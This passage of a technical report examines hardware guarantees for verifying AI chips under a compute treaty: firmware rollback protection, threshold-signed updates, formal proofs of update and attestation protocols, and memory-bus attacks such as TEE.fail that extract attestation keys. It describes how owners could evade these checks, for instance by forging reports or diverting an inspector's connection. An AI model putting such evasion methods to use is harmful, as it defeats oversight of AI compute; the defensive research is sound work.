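| Fuses | A blown fuse is very hard to restore | No | Each increase uses up a fuse |
| Secure memory inside the chip | Only trusted code can write to it | No | Hard to make on the most advanced processes |
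| Authenticated external memory | A tag on the contents and a second counter inside the chip | Yes | Old contents still have valid tags |

Fuses are the simplest choice for firmware versions. With 256 of them, a chip could take one update a month for 21 years. They are unsuitable for anything that changes often, because a processor that used one each hour to protect its training log would run out in less than 11 days.

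Rewritable memory inside the chip would suit the log better, but manufacturers often can't put it there. Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues point out that such memory may need a different manufacturing process from the processor. This may be less of a problem for a guarantee processor on a separate chiplet or a network card, which can use an older process than the AI chip.

Their own design stores firmware in external memory and encrypts and authenticates it with a secret key held in fuses. Authentication alone doesn't prevent a rollback. The owner can copy the entire memory while version 7 is installed and restore the copy after an update. Its authentication tag will still be correct because the processor computed it. The start-up code therefore compares the stored version with a counter in fuses.

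Firmware storage doesn't need the secret key, and relying on it creates a weakness. In the design Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues describe, the start-up code checks the tag and the version number but doesn't check the vendor's signature again, so a thief who extracted the key could give any code a valid tag and the current version number. If the start-up code instead checked the signed manifest each time and compared its version with the fuses, rollback protection for the firmware would not depend on any secret in the chip. The training log would still need a key, because no outside party signs it.

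### Licences and clocks

A counter stops an owner from going back to version 7 after an update, but the owner can still refuse the update and stay on version 7. This is often acceptable for attestation, since the chip reports which version it runs and the verifier can reject an old one. It is not enough for a rule that the chip must enforce. For such rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a regularly renewed licence, which is a signed message that names a minimum firmware version. The processor would stop the AI chip if the licence has run out or the chip's firmware is older than the minimum.

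Suppose a chip receives a three-month licence on 1 January that requires at least version 7 of the rules. On 2 January the signers publish version 8, which contains a stricter rule. The owner can keep using version 7 until the licence expires on 1 April, almost three months later. If renewal dates are spread evenly across all chips, the average delay is about six weeks. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators. Licences can arrive by any route, including a one-way link called a data diode, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

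The chip also has to track how much time has passed. It could count its own clock cycles, but the count stops when the chip is switched off, so an owner could store a thousand freshly licensed chips and run them under the old rules a year later. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk and suggest usage reports as a remedy. A real-time clock that keeps running without mains power avoids the risk.

Getting the time from outside has its own weakness, as shown in Uptane, an update framework for cars. A car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). Many have no accurate clock, so they rely on time from outside to check whether signed descriptions of updates have expired. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can keep a car's software from being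 updated without stealing any key, by blocking the messages that carry the time and replaying an old description. Because the ECU's clock doesn't advance, the ECU never treats the old description as expired.

The attack works because the Uptane standard didn't require an ECU to stop an update when the time was missing, and the accompanying deployment advice contradicted itself on this point. A trustworthy time source would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker only has to block that source. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane V.2.0.0* (2022) records that the standard no longer required a dedicated time server, which left manufacturers to choose the source.

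The owner of an AI chip can block messages in the same way, so a processor that loses track of time should treat its licence as expired. To restart, it could send a nonce and wait for a signed message that contains the nonce and the time. This would sometimes stop an honest owner's chips after a power failure.

### What to prove about updates

A modeller can state the main guarantees as lemmas for Tamarin or ProVerif. The first is that accepted versions never fall:

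Accepted(*D*, *v*) at *i* ∧ Accepted(*D*, *v*′) at *j* ∧ *i* < *j* ⇒ *v* < *v*′

Here *D* is a chip and *v* and *v*′ are version numbers. A similar lemma for start-up would use ≤, because a chip normally starts the same version many times.

The second lemma concerns approval. An obvious way to put it is that every accepted update had *k* approvals or *k* revealed keys. But this is false for a 3-of-5 rule, because a thief with one stolen key needs only two genuine approvals, perhaps for an update that two states support and the others oppose. The correct version combines the two:

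Accepted(*D*, *M*) at *i* ⇒ at least *k* different signers on *D*'s list at that time had each approved *M* or lost their key before *i*

The signer list also needs a lemma. A thief who once collects *k* keys can install his own list, and every later update will then have real approvals from the signers on that list. The modeller has to trace each list back to the one installed at the factory. As with attestation, the model needs a lemma that at least one update can succeed.

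Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues used ProVerif to prove properties like the first two for their network device. They showed that the hardened processor runs only firmware that the vendor created and signed, and that it never runs a version lower than one it has already run.

Two details limit how far these results apply to a guarantee processor. The model has one vendor, whose key never leaks, so it includes neither *k*-of-*n* approval nor a key-reveal rule. The printed formula for version order also uses different chip identifiers for its two events and never requires them to be equal, so read literally, it would forbid one device from starting version 1 after another had started version 2. The accompanying text refers to "a given MTCB", the paper's name for the processor, so the identifiers were presumably meant to match. An auditor would need to check the query in the ProVerif file.

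### Formal analyses of existing update systems

The best-known general design is The Update Framework (TUF), which protects software repositories. It divides signing among several roles, such as one that lists the trusted files. *ASSURED* (2018) notes that everything these roles sign has an expiry date. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), threshold signatures, separate roles and key replacement allow TUF to survive the theft of some keys. A guarantee processor needs much the same tools.

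Uptane adapts TUF to cars and has attracted the most formal analysis. It uses two repositories. One holds the software images and should keep its keys offline. The other, called the director, assigns images to each car and keeps its keys online so that it can respond automatically. Powerful ECUs check both repositories, but weaker ones may check only the director's list of images.

Boureanu (2024), in *Formally Verifying the Security and Privacy of an Adopted Standard for Software-Update*, modelled Uptane 2.0 in Tamarin and found several flaws, which she reported to the Uptane Alliance. Some proofs took more than 20 hours on servers with 400 GB of memory, and others never finished. Lorch and colleagues also tried Tamarin alone and had the same problem. This is partly because each update takes at least ten steps, and partly because the important properties compare numbers, such as versions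 and times, which slows Tamarin down.

They then split the work between two tools. Tamarin determined, for each connection, whether an attacker could forge messages, only replay old ones, or do neither. Kind 2, a general model checker that handles arithmetic well, took the attacker's abilities as input and searched for attacks. Together, the tools gave a definite answer in 69 of 72 cases (eight properties under nine sets of assumptions about the attacker) and found all five known vulnerabilities and six new ones.

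On the weaker ECUs, the proof rules out a rollback if the attacker controls only the connections outside the car. If he also controls the network inside the car, the tool neither found an attack nor proved that none exists. An attacker with the director's stolen keys can force a rollback. A guarantee processor should therefore check all *k* signatures itself rather than leave part of the checking to the host server.

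These results assume that the manufacturer uses all of Uptane's optional protections. Two of them are rules about version numbers, which a manufacturer might omit if it regards two images as interchangeable. Lorch and colleagues found that if both rules are omitted, an attacker who has stolen no key can bring back an older image by replaying its description and blocking time updates. A designer who considered each omission separately could easily miss the attack, because neither is obviously dangerous. The version number in the manifest above is compulsory for this reason.

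The Uptane standards body accepted the findings. By the time the paper appeared in 2024, the standards body had fixed the flaws behind two of the new attacks, both of which replayed a car's old reports about its installed software. It was still working on the freeze attack.

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) uses ProVerif to analyse UniSUF, another update design for cars. It reports that UniSUF meets all its goals, including preventing an attacker from returning a vehicle to a previous software version. The abstract lists liveness, meaning that every update eventually finishes, among the verified properties, but the paper later explains that its argument for liveness is informal and was not proved mechanically. The argument also assumes that messages arrive within a fixed time, which fails if the attacker is the chip's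 owner, who can unplug the cable.

*Towards Formal Security Verification of Over-the-Air Update Protocol*, by Ponsard and Darquennes, models UpKit, an update protocol for small connected devices, in Tamarin. According to Hagen and colleagues, it verifies that the firmware arrives unaltered and that update requests are fresh, but does not cover every property that an update needs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has developed SUIT for the same kind of device. Dejon, Caputo and colleagues (2019) observe in *Automated Security Analysis of IoT Software Updates* that SUIT protects the integrity and confidentiality of an update but does not examine what the new software does. The lemmas above do not cover this either, so if three states sign a rule with a loophole, every chip will install it and every proof about the update protocol will still hold.

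### How many signatures to require

Suppose that a thief obtains each of the five keys with probability 5 per cent, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule, he can approve his own update if he gets at least three:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

This is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key. A higher threshold makes forgery even less likely but makes it easier to block an update. The table assumes that each signer also has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, for example because the key is lost or the state refuses to sign.

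| Signatures required out of five | Chance that a thief can sign an update | Chance that the signers cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The risk also grows the longer the signers keep the same keys. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in one year, it has a 22.6 per cent chance over five years, and the 3-of-5 rule then fails with a probability of 8 per cent. If the signers replace all the keys every year, the five-year risk of failure is only about 0.6 per cent, provided that the chips install each new list. A chip that stays on the old list still accepts the old keys, which is another reason for licences to require recent versions.

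The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the 5 per cent figure. Suppose three of the five states buy the same model of signing device, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a flaw that lets a thief copy all three keys. If each key's total risk is still 5 per cent, and the rest of that risk is independent, the chance that the rule fails rises to about 1.1 per cent, roughly nine times as high as before. Adding more states that use the same device would not bring the risk below 1 per cent.

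Besides signing devices, the states might share a cryptographic library, or they might all sign a file that one contractor compiled. If they rely on one contractor, an attacker can corrupt its build and let the states sign it, without needing their keys. Each signer should compile the published source code on its own equipment and sign only if the hash of the resulting file matches the others'.

Lost and withheld keys do the most harm when a repair is urgent. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in version 8, and the repaired version 9 is ready. E has lost its key, and C and D refuse to sign until the others agree to an unrelated change in the rules. A and B cannot approve the repair on their own. The parties that issue licences must then either renew them for firmware with a known flaw or let them expire, which would stop every chip.

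Requiring fewer signatures for repairs would help only if the chip could distinguish repairs from other updates. It can check that a parameter stays within a range, but not whether new code that fixes a bug also weakens a rule. The signers can at least replace lost keys promptly. Once one of the five keys is lost, the chance that the signers cannot produce three signatures rises from 0.12 to 1.4 per cent. If three are lost, nobody can approve a new list of signers, and the chips can never accept another update.

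Licences need a threshold too, because any group that can block them can shut down other countries' chips. Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback for this case, a minimal version of the rules that nobody can revoke and that lets the chip keep running at reduced speed. It would protect owners against a signer who withholds approval to apply pressure. However, if someone found a flaw in the fallback, the signers could not fix it without the owners' cooperation, and an owner who wanted to escape the rules would have no reason to cooperate.

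## Proving the state of a chip to a remote verifier

A verifier can refuse an old firmware version only if she can trust the chip's report of what it is running. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already produce signed reports of this kind for confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that let customers rent a server without trusting the company that operates it. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. The software checks the GPU's report before sending any data to the GPU.

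Nvidia publishes few details of the system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it from patents, driver code and messages they intercepted on a server with H100 GPUs.

### From a fused secret to a signed report

The attestation of an H100 goes as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
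2. At start-up, code in ROM loads the first replaceable firmware and checks its signature. The GPU mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, much as DICE does.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, checks each signature and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier requests the report, which contains 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. The GPU signs it with the attestation key.
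5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's reference values for them. These files have their own signatures and certificate chain.
6. The verifier compares every record with the permitted values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

| Certificate | Key that signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
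| Device identity | Nvidia's provisioning authority | The GPU |
| Provisioner | Nvidia's authority for that GPU model | The driver |
| Model | Nvidia's root key | The driver |
| Root | Its own key | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier ignores it because a corrupted driver could supply a false root and a full chain of false certificates below it.

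A guarantee processor could use the same sequence, but parties other than Nvidia would have to run parts of it. Nvidia issues the certificates, decides which to revoke and publishes the reference values. Most of the firmware is closed-source, so outsiders can't compile it and calculate the hashes themselves. If Nvidia added the hash of altered firmware to the reference values, perhaps because a government ordered it to, that firmware would pass verification. States that don't trust the US government would want to derive the reference values from published source code.

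The verifier also runs in the wrong place for an inspection. Nvidia's customers run it in their own virtual machine, which makes sense when the cloud company is the suspected attacker. Under a compute treaty, the customer may be the one cheating and could falsely report that the check succeeded. The inspector therefore has to send her own nonce and check the certificates and signatures on her own computer.

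Even a genuine report only identifies the firmware, which may still have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the content of their commands but leave most of the control data readable. An attacker who controls the server can change some of this data, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands while the GPU still passes attestation. The researchers also couldn't establish which of the GPU's internal processors performs the attestation, because an Nvidia talk names one and Nvidia's patents name another. They consider this unimportant because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts Nvidia, but an auditor needs to know which code can use the attestation key.

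### How SPDM connects two components

The driver and the GPU agree on their encryption keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). DMTF, an industry consortium, maintains this standard, and Intel, Google, Nvidia and other large companies support it. In SPDM, the Requester starts the exchange and the Responder replies. For an H100, the driver is the Requester and the GPU is the Responder.

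The two sides first negotiate a protocol version, their capabilities and the algorithms they will use. The Requester can then ask for the Responder's certificates, send a challenge or request measurements. A challenge is a nonce that the Responder signs with its private key. Measurements describe the device's firmware, settings and state. All these requests are optional, and the Requester may open an encrypted session without making any of them.

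In a certificate session, the two sides use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The Requester sends *g*ᵃ and the Responder sends *g*ᵇ. Both then calculate *g*ᵃᵇ and derive their session keys from it. An eavesdropper who sees only the two messages cannot calculate this value. The Responder signs the exchange to prove its identity, but the Requester stays anonymous unless the Responder asks it to sign as well.

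A pre-shared-key session needs no signatures. Both devices hold a secret key from the factory and derive the session keys from it. Each then sends an HMAC over the messages so far. Only a device with the factory key should be able to compute this HMAC, so it proves the sender's identity. SPDM also supports sessions that use public keys stored on the devices at the factory. These work much like certificate sessions.

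On an H100, one SPDM session produces a master secret, from which the driver and the GPU derive 44 keys. Different engines have different keys, and the copy engines also use separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel programs. This limits the damage if one derived key leaks, though anyone with the master secret could derive all of them.

### An attack that switches between modes

In 2023 Cremers, Dax and Naska analysed SPDM with four separate Tamarin models, because the whole protocol was too complex to handle at once. One model covered device attestation, and the other three each covered one kind of session. Each model had between 22 and 41 rules, and Tamarin proved the main security properties in all four.

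Cremers and colleagues later combined everything in one model with 71 rules and 42 lemmas. They expected it to be secure. Instead, Tamarin found that an attacker who knows no secret key can pass as the holder of a pre-shared key:

1. The attacker negotiates with the Responder and starts a certificate session. Both sides calculate *g*ᵃᵇ and derive the same session keys. At this point the attacker is an anonymous Requester, which the protocol allows.
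2. The attacker should now send FINISH, the message that completes a certificate session. He sends PSK_FINISH instead, which completes a pre-shared-key session.
3. PSK_FINISH must contain an HMAC over the negotiation and the pre-shared-key exchange. No such exchange has taken place, so that part of the record is empty. The attacker computes the HMAC with a key from the certificate session.
4. The Responder uses its stored session key and the same empty record, and gets the same HMAC. It concludes that the Requester knows the pre-shared key and opens an authenticated session.

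The Responder did not record which kind of session it had started, and it used the same stored keys to finish either kind. In a certificate session, the HMAC shows only that both sides saw the same messages. The Responder accepted the HMAC as proof of identity because PSK_FINISH normally comes from someone with the factory key.

This attack lets an attacker impersonate the Requester but not forge the device's signed measurements, which still require the device's private key. For a guarantee processor, the harm would depend on what it allows an authenticated Requester to do. If it released usage logs to, or accepted counts from, any device with the shared key, the attacker could read the logs or submit false counts.

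Cremers and colleagues confirmed the attack on libspdm, the official reference code. They replaced the ordinary Requester's call to FINISH with one to PSK_FINISH and left the Responder unchanged. Every version from 1.0.0 (December 2021) to 2.3.1 (January 2023) was vulnerable. A separate implementation in Rust had the same flaw, so it came from the standard rather than from a coding error in libspdm. DMTF registered the libspdm vulnerability as CVE-2023-31127, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10, and released a patch about two months after the report.

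The four earlier proofs were correct for devices that support only one kind of session. Modelling style also mattered. Cremers and colleagues gave each step its own rule and let a device take that step whenever the standard allows it. In ProVerif, it would have been natural to write the pre-shared-key session as one process that receives the opening message and then PSK_FINISH. That process could never receive PSK_FINISH after a certificate exchange, so a model of the complete protocol would still have missed the attack.

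### The repair and what its proof covers

In the repaired protocol, the Responder sets a flag to true if it has started a pre-shared-key session and to false otherwise. It then accepts PSK_FINISH only if the flag is true, and FINISH only if it is false. The flag is false for both certificate sessions and sessions with stored public keys, so Cremers and colleagues recommend that implementers record the exact mode.

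With the check in the model, Tamarin proved four guarantees:

- The Responder is who it claims to be.
- Its measurements arrive unaltered.
- Both sides authenticate each other in sessions that require this.
- The attacker does not learn the handshake secret, from which the session keys come.

These guarantees hold for all three kinds of session together. The modelled attacker controls the network and can obtain false certificates for honest devices, but the stated threat model does not include theft of a device's own key. Starting from the earlier models, the work took one person three to four months, a small expense compared with replacing a generation of chips. The final proofs ran in under three hours.

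DMTF has added the check to the standard, but the proof covers only version 1.2. Version 1.3 lets a Requester install any number of trusted public keys while the protocol is running. Version 1.4, from 2025, adds post-quantum algorithms and appears to be the current version. Apparently nobody has published a formal analysis of either newer version as a whole, so a builder who adopts either would have to extend the model.

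Cremers and colleagues also describe hazards that the repair does not remove. Manufacturers may define their own requests, and one badly designed request can undo most of the guarantees. Certificates need not contain the device's identifier. If a Responder saves memory by keeping certificates from earlier connections, a device may be able to claim another device's name and authenticate with its own valid certificate.

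### When an up-to-date report hides old firmware

SEV-SNP protects confidential virtual machines on AMD's server processors. A small security processor signs reports that identify the chip, its firmware version and the virtual machine's software. It derives the signing key from the firmware version and a chip secret, so a verifier can reject reports signed by firmware that lacks the latest fixes.

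*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) models the commands and messages of SEV-SNP in Tamarin, using 43 rules. The attacker in the model controls the cloud provider and can use key-reveal rules to steal keys, including AMD's own signing keys. The analysis covered 114 properties and took about six hours of computing time. Of these properties, 42 were about security, and Tamarin proved 37 of them.

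Some of the successful proofs have long lists of exceptions. For instance, a guest can ask the security processor for a secret key to encrypt its files. Paradžik and colleagues proved that this key stays secret unless the attacker obtains any of five other keys. They also proved that honest parties never use the same nonce twice with one key, even when the provider saves a guest to disk and later restores it. This depends on a check that the restored copy is the latest one. When they removed the check from the model, the attacker could restore an older copy and make the guest reuse a nonce.

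All five failures involve live migration, which moves a running guest to another computer. The messages between a guest and the security processor do not say which computer they belong to. Suppose computer A has old firmware with a known flaw, and computer B is up to date:

1. The guest on A asks for an attestation report.
2. The provider intercepts the request and moves the guest to B, together with the key that protects its messages.
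3. The provider delivers the request to B's security processor, which signs a report with B's name and firmware version.

The guest's owner now believes the guest was on B when it requested the report. Binding each message to one computer would prevent this, but the provider could still run the guest on A, move it to B just before each request and move it back afterwards. Every report would be true when B signed it, but the owner would see reports from current firmware and wrongly conclude that the guest had never run on older firmware.

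The researchers propose that the migration agent, the trusted guest that manages these moves, should refuse to move a guest between computers with different firmware versions. With this rule in the model, every computer on which the guest has run has the firmware version stated in the report. AMD's specification made the agent responsible for enforcing a migration policy but did not define that policy.

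Paradžik and colleagues reported the problem to AMD but did not try the attacks on real hardware, partly because no open-source hypervisor supported migration for SEV-SNP. The attacks don't work on guests whose owners forbid migration. Even for guests that can migrate, the team proved that every report the owner accepts was requested by a genuine guest on some computer. The model leaves out firmware updates and allows each guest at most two migrations.

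A training run can move between chips, so a developer can do most of it on chips with flawed firmware, copy the model to a chip with updated firmware and request the attestation there. To prevent this, the log that guarantee processors pass along with the data could include the lowest firmware version that has counted each session. The official's check would then cover the whole history of the run.

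### Parts of the system that attestation leaves out

A model should also cover how the system is set up. Sardar found the broken guarantees in TDX, Intel's equivalent, by including the initialisation phase in his model. Earlier work had considered only the attestation protocol, so it could not have found them. A model of a guarantee processor should likewise start at the factory, where the manufacturer certifies the device's key.

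SGX, an older Intel technology, protects a single program, called an enclave, from the rest of the computer. *PRA-TLS* observes that attestation covers the enclave but not the application that calls it. A malicious application can give a genuine enclave false inputs, and the attestation still succeeds. An AI chip's owner could similarly label the results of an earlier training run as new data.

*PRA-TLS* adds a trusted program that measures the calling application and includes the result in the attestation. The design assumes that an attacker cannot modify the Linux kernel after start-up, but an owner with full control of the server might well be able to do so. A guarantee processor should therefore not depend on measurements that the server makes.

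### Attestation over an encrypted connection

An official would probably contact the chip through TLS. TLS normally proves a server's name, while attestation proves what software a machine is running. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that having both proofs is not enough if they come from different machines.

RA-TLS, a design from Intel, puts the attestation inside the TLS certificate. The server creates a temporary key pair, and its attestation key signs a hash of the temporary public key together with the software state. The server sends this evidence in a certificate that it signs with the temporary key, in place of an ordinary certificate with its name. It also signs the TLS handshake, the opening exchange of messages, with the temporary key. TLS-a, a draft submitted to the IETF, adds a nonce *n* from the client:

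evidence = Sign(attestation key, *n* ‖ H(temporary public key) ‖ software state)

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports that neither design verifies which server the client has reached. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a protected environment. An attacker who has the attestation key of just one such machine can pose as any server and read what the client sends. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a proposal by individuals that the IETF has not endorsed, states that physical attacks such as TEE.fail have made this practical.

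A chip owner could deceive the official without stealing a key by diverting the official's connection from a chip with altered firmware to an unaltered one, whose evidence would be genuine. The same failure occurred in the small Tamarin example when the signed message left out the chip's name.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) reports results from ProVerif models of both designs. The attacker in these models may obtain the attestation key, the temporary key or the server's long-term key, and the models specify which of these thefts each security goal must withstand.

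| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The client has reached the intended server | Fails | Fails |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Fails | Fails |
| Both sides agree on all the settings | Fails | Fails |

Sardar then tested five repairs to TLS-a. In one, the server signs the handshake twice, once with a long-term key that has an ordinary certificate and once with the temporary key. All five repairs authenticate the server, but only one ties the evidence to the connection's Diffie-Hellman secret, by including a value derived from that secret in the data that the attestation key signs.

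None of the five ties the evidence to the final keys that encrypt the application's data. TLS derives these keys from a record of the whole handshake, including the evidence, so the server must sign the evidence before it can calculate them. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) proposed moving attestation to after the handshake, when the keys already exist.

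IETF's *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026), another unendorsed proposal, claims that seven ways of linking evidence to a handshake are all insecure. These methods use nonces, the server's public key, a value available early in the handshake, or combinations of these, but none uses a secret that the client and server have just agreed on.

*Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TLS-a draft's developers have withdrawn it, and that four implementations have shut down or moved to attestation after the handshake. The document, dated 26 November, lists 20 published vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical, and describes Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing as still vulnerable. Sardar led both the analyses and this document, so someone independent should check its severity claims. The withdrawal of the draft and the changes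 to the code are stronger evidence that the problem is real.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes TLSLatch, a design that requires no changes to applications or certificates. TLSLatch attests that the server's Diffie-Hellman value for the current connection came from a protected environment, while the ordinary certificate still proves the server's name.

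### A signed message for a guarantee processor

These failures suggest what a guarantee processor should sign. After the TLS handshake, the official sends a nonce, and the chip returns:

Sign(attestation key, purpose ‖ *D* ‖ *n* ‖ *b* ‖ *R* ‖ *v* ‖ claim)

*D* is the chip's name, *n* is the nonce, and *b* is a value that both sides derive from the final secrets of the connection. *R* is the record of the firmware that started. The version *v* is the lowest that has contributed to the claim, such as a count of operations. Each field prevents a particular form of cheating:

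| Field | What the owner could do without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Present a signature made for another task as an attestation |
| *D* | Let another chip answer |
| *n* | Replay an old answer |
| *b* | Pass on evidence from a different connection |
| *R* | Run altered firmware |
| *v* | Count on old firmware and attest from an updated chip |

The official must check *b* against her own end of the connection and, as in the Tamarin example, look up the public key registered for *D*.

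The attestation key should sign only these messages. Opening encrypted sessions, decrypting data and authenticating other chips should each use a separate key, derived with a label that identifies its purpose. SPDM's session keys differ between modes only because the message records used to derive them differ. Cremers and colleagues had to add labels to their model to help Tamarin distinguish the keys, and they recommend adding explicit labels to the standard.

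A guarantee processor that uses SPDM could support only certificate sessions and leave out pre-shared keys, manufacturer-defined requests and the installation of new keys during a session. The mode-switch attack would then be impossible, because the chip would have no code to accept PSK_FINISH. Leaving out options also makes the analysis easier, since its difficulty often grows exponentially with the size of the model. If the chip needs a second mode to work with existing servers, that mode should have separate keys and stored state. The team should analyse both modes in one model, along with start-up, updates and certification at the factory.

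## How secret keys are taken from chips and what protects them

A well-designed attestation message proves nothing if the chip's owner has a copy of the attestation key. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* how to obtain such keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They used an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the data passing through. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

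The attacker must also control the server's operating system, as the server's owner already does, to make the data of interest pass through the one memory channel the equipment can monitor.

### How encrypted memory revealed a key

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt protected memory, so the interposer records only ciphertext. But they encrypt deterministically, which means that the ciphertext depends on nothing except the encryption key, the address and the data:

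*C* = E(*k*, address, data)

If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext but can recognise the repetition. If he also knows what the program wrote the first time, he knows what it wrote the second time.

ECDSA signing can produce such repetitions. The signer multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by the signature's secret random number *k*. To save time, the program first fills a table with small multiples of the point. It then works through *k* a few bits at a time and uses the matching table entry at each step. The contents of the table are public, so the attacker can record the ciphertext of each entry and later recognise which one the program is using. If each step handles four bits, 64 matches reveal a 256-bit *k*. The private key *d* then follows from the signature (*r*, *s*) and the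 message hash *h*:

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

Here *n* is a public constant of the curve. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

The researchers attacked a small Intel program that attestation for both SGX and TDX relies on. The program's key certifies the machine's attestation keys. With a copy of that key, the researchers could certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked on any computer. The machine they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier would have had no reason to distrust it.

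On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted a different kind of key, which OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine. The code was secret-independent, but the data it wrote to memory still depended on the key. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the server's software but does not hide the signals on the memory bus.

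### Passing Nvidia's attestation without a protected GPU

The researchers did not have to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU. The software that checks the GPU runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the customer relies on the server processor's report to confirm that this software is genuine. An attacker who forges that report can run the software without any protection and make it give false information about the GPU.

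Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They demonstrated this on a host for programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while the work ran outside any protected environment.

A compute treaty that relied on such a system would have the same weakness, even if Nvidia's own keys were safe. The guarantee processor therefore needs to sign its own measurements of the AI chip, without depending on a report from the server's processor.

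### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD do not regard TEE.fail as a flaw they have to fix. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), which covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

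The security writer Schneier (2025) replies in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about how companies use these products, since a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers. But Intel had published the limitation in 2021, so anyone who relied on protection against interposers did so without a promise from Intel. A treaty cannot rely on a product whose maker does not claim to protect against attackers with physical access.

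The manufacturers treat software attacks differently from physical ones. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack from April 2026 that forges SEV-SNP reports without physical access. AMD registered it as a vulnerability and released firmware updates.

TEE.fail has no comparable fix. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption circuit through a microcode update, its usual way of correcting processors already in use. An older version of SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Sakurai (2026) writes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons, and that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

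The main response so far has been to prove where a machine is or who runs it. Intel has introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a certificate for each machine's unique identifier. AMD offers cloud companies an attestation key that ties a report to the company. Sakurai's design works with processors from several manufacturers and adds about five milliseconds to a check. These measures help a bank that trusts its cloud provider but fears that someone else will impersonate the provider, but not an inspector who suspects the owner. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines. The measures could support a treaty only if a party that both sides trusted had custody of the chips.

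### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Three related attacks also place an interposer on the memory bus, but they differ in what the interposer does and what the attacker gains.

| Attack | Memory | Action of the interposer | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 | Reading and changing SGX memory |
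| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | Forged TDX reports without a stolen key |

WireTap preceded TEE.fail and came from the same two universities. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the attack's cost below $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted the key within 45 minutes.

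Battering RAM, which KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through the unprotected address. Intel accepts that both attacks can reach SGX attestation keys. It recommends the cryptographic integrity mode on newer Xeon processors as additional protection against Battering RAM.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of that advice by exploiting memory that lacks freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest data written. An interposer board makes the memory module silently discard a write, so the processor later reads the old contents, which still decrypt correctly. The board runs at the memory's full speed, and someone can install it in minutes.

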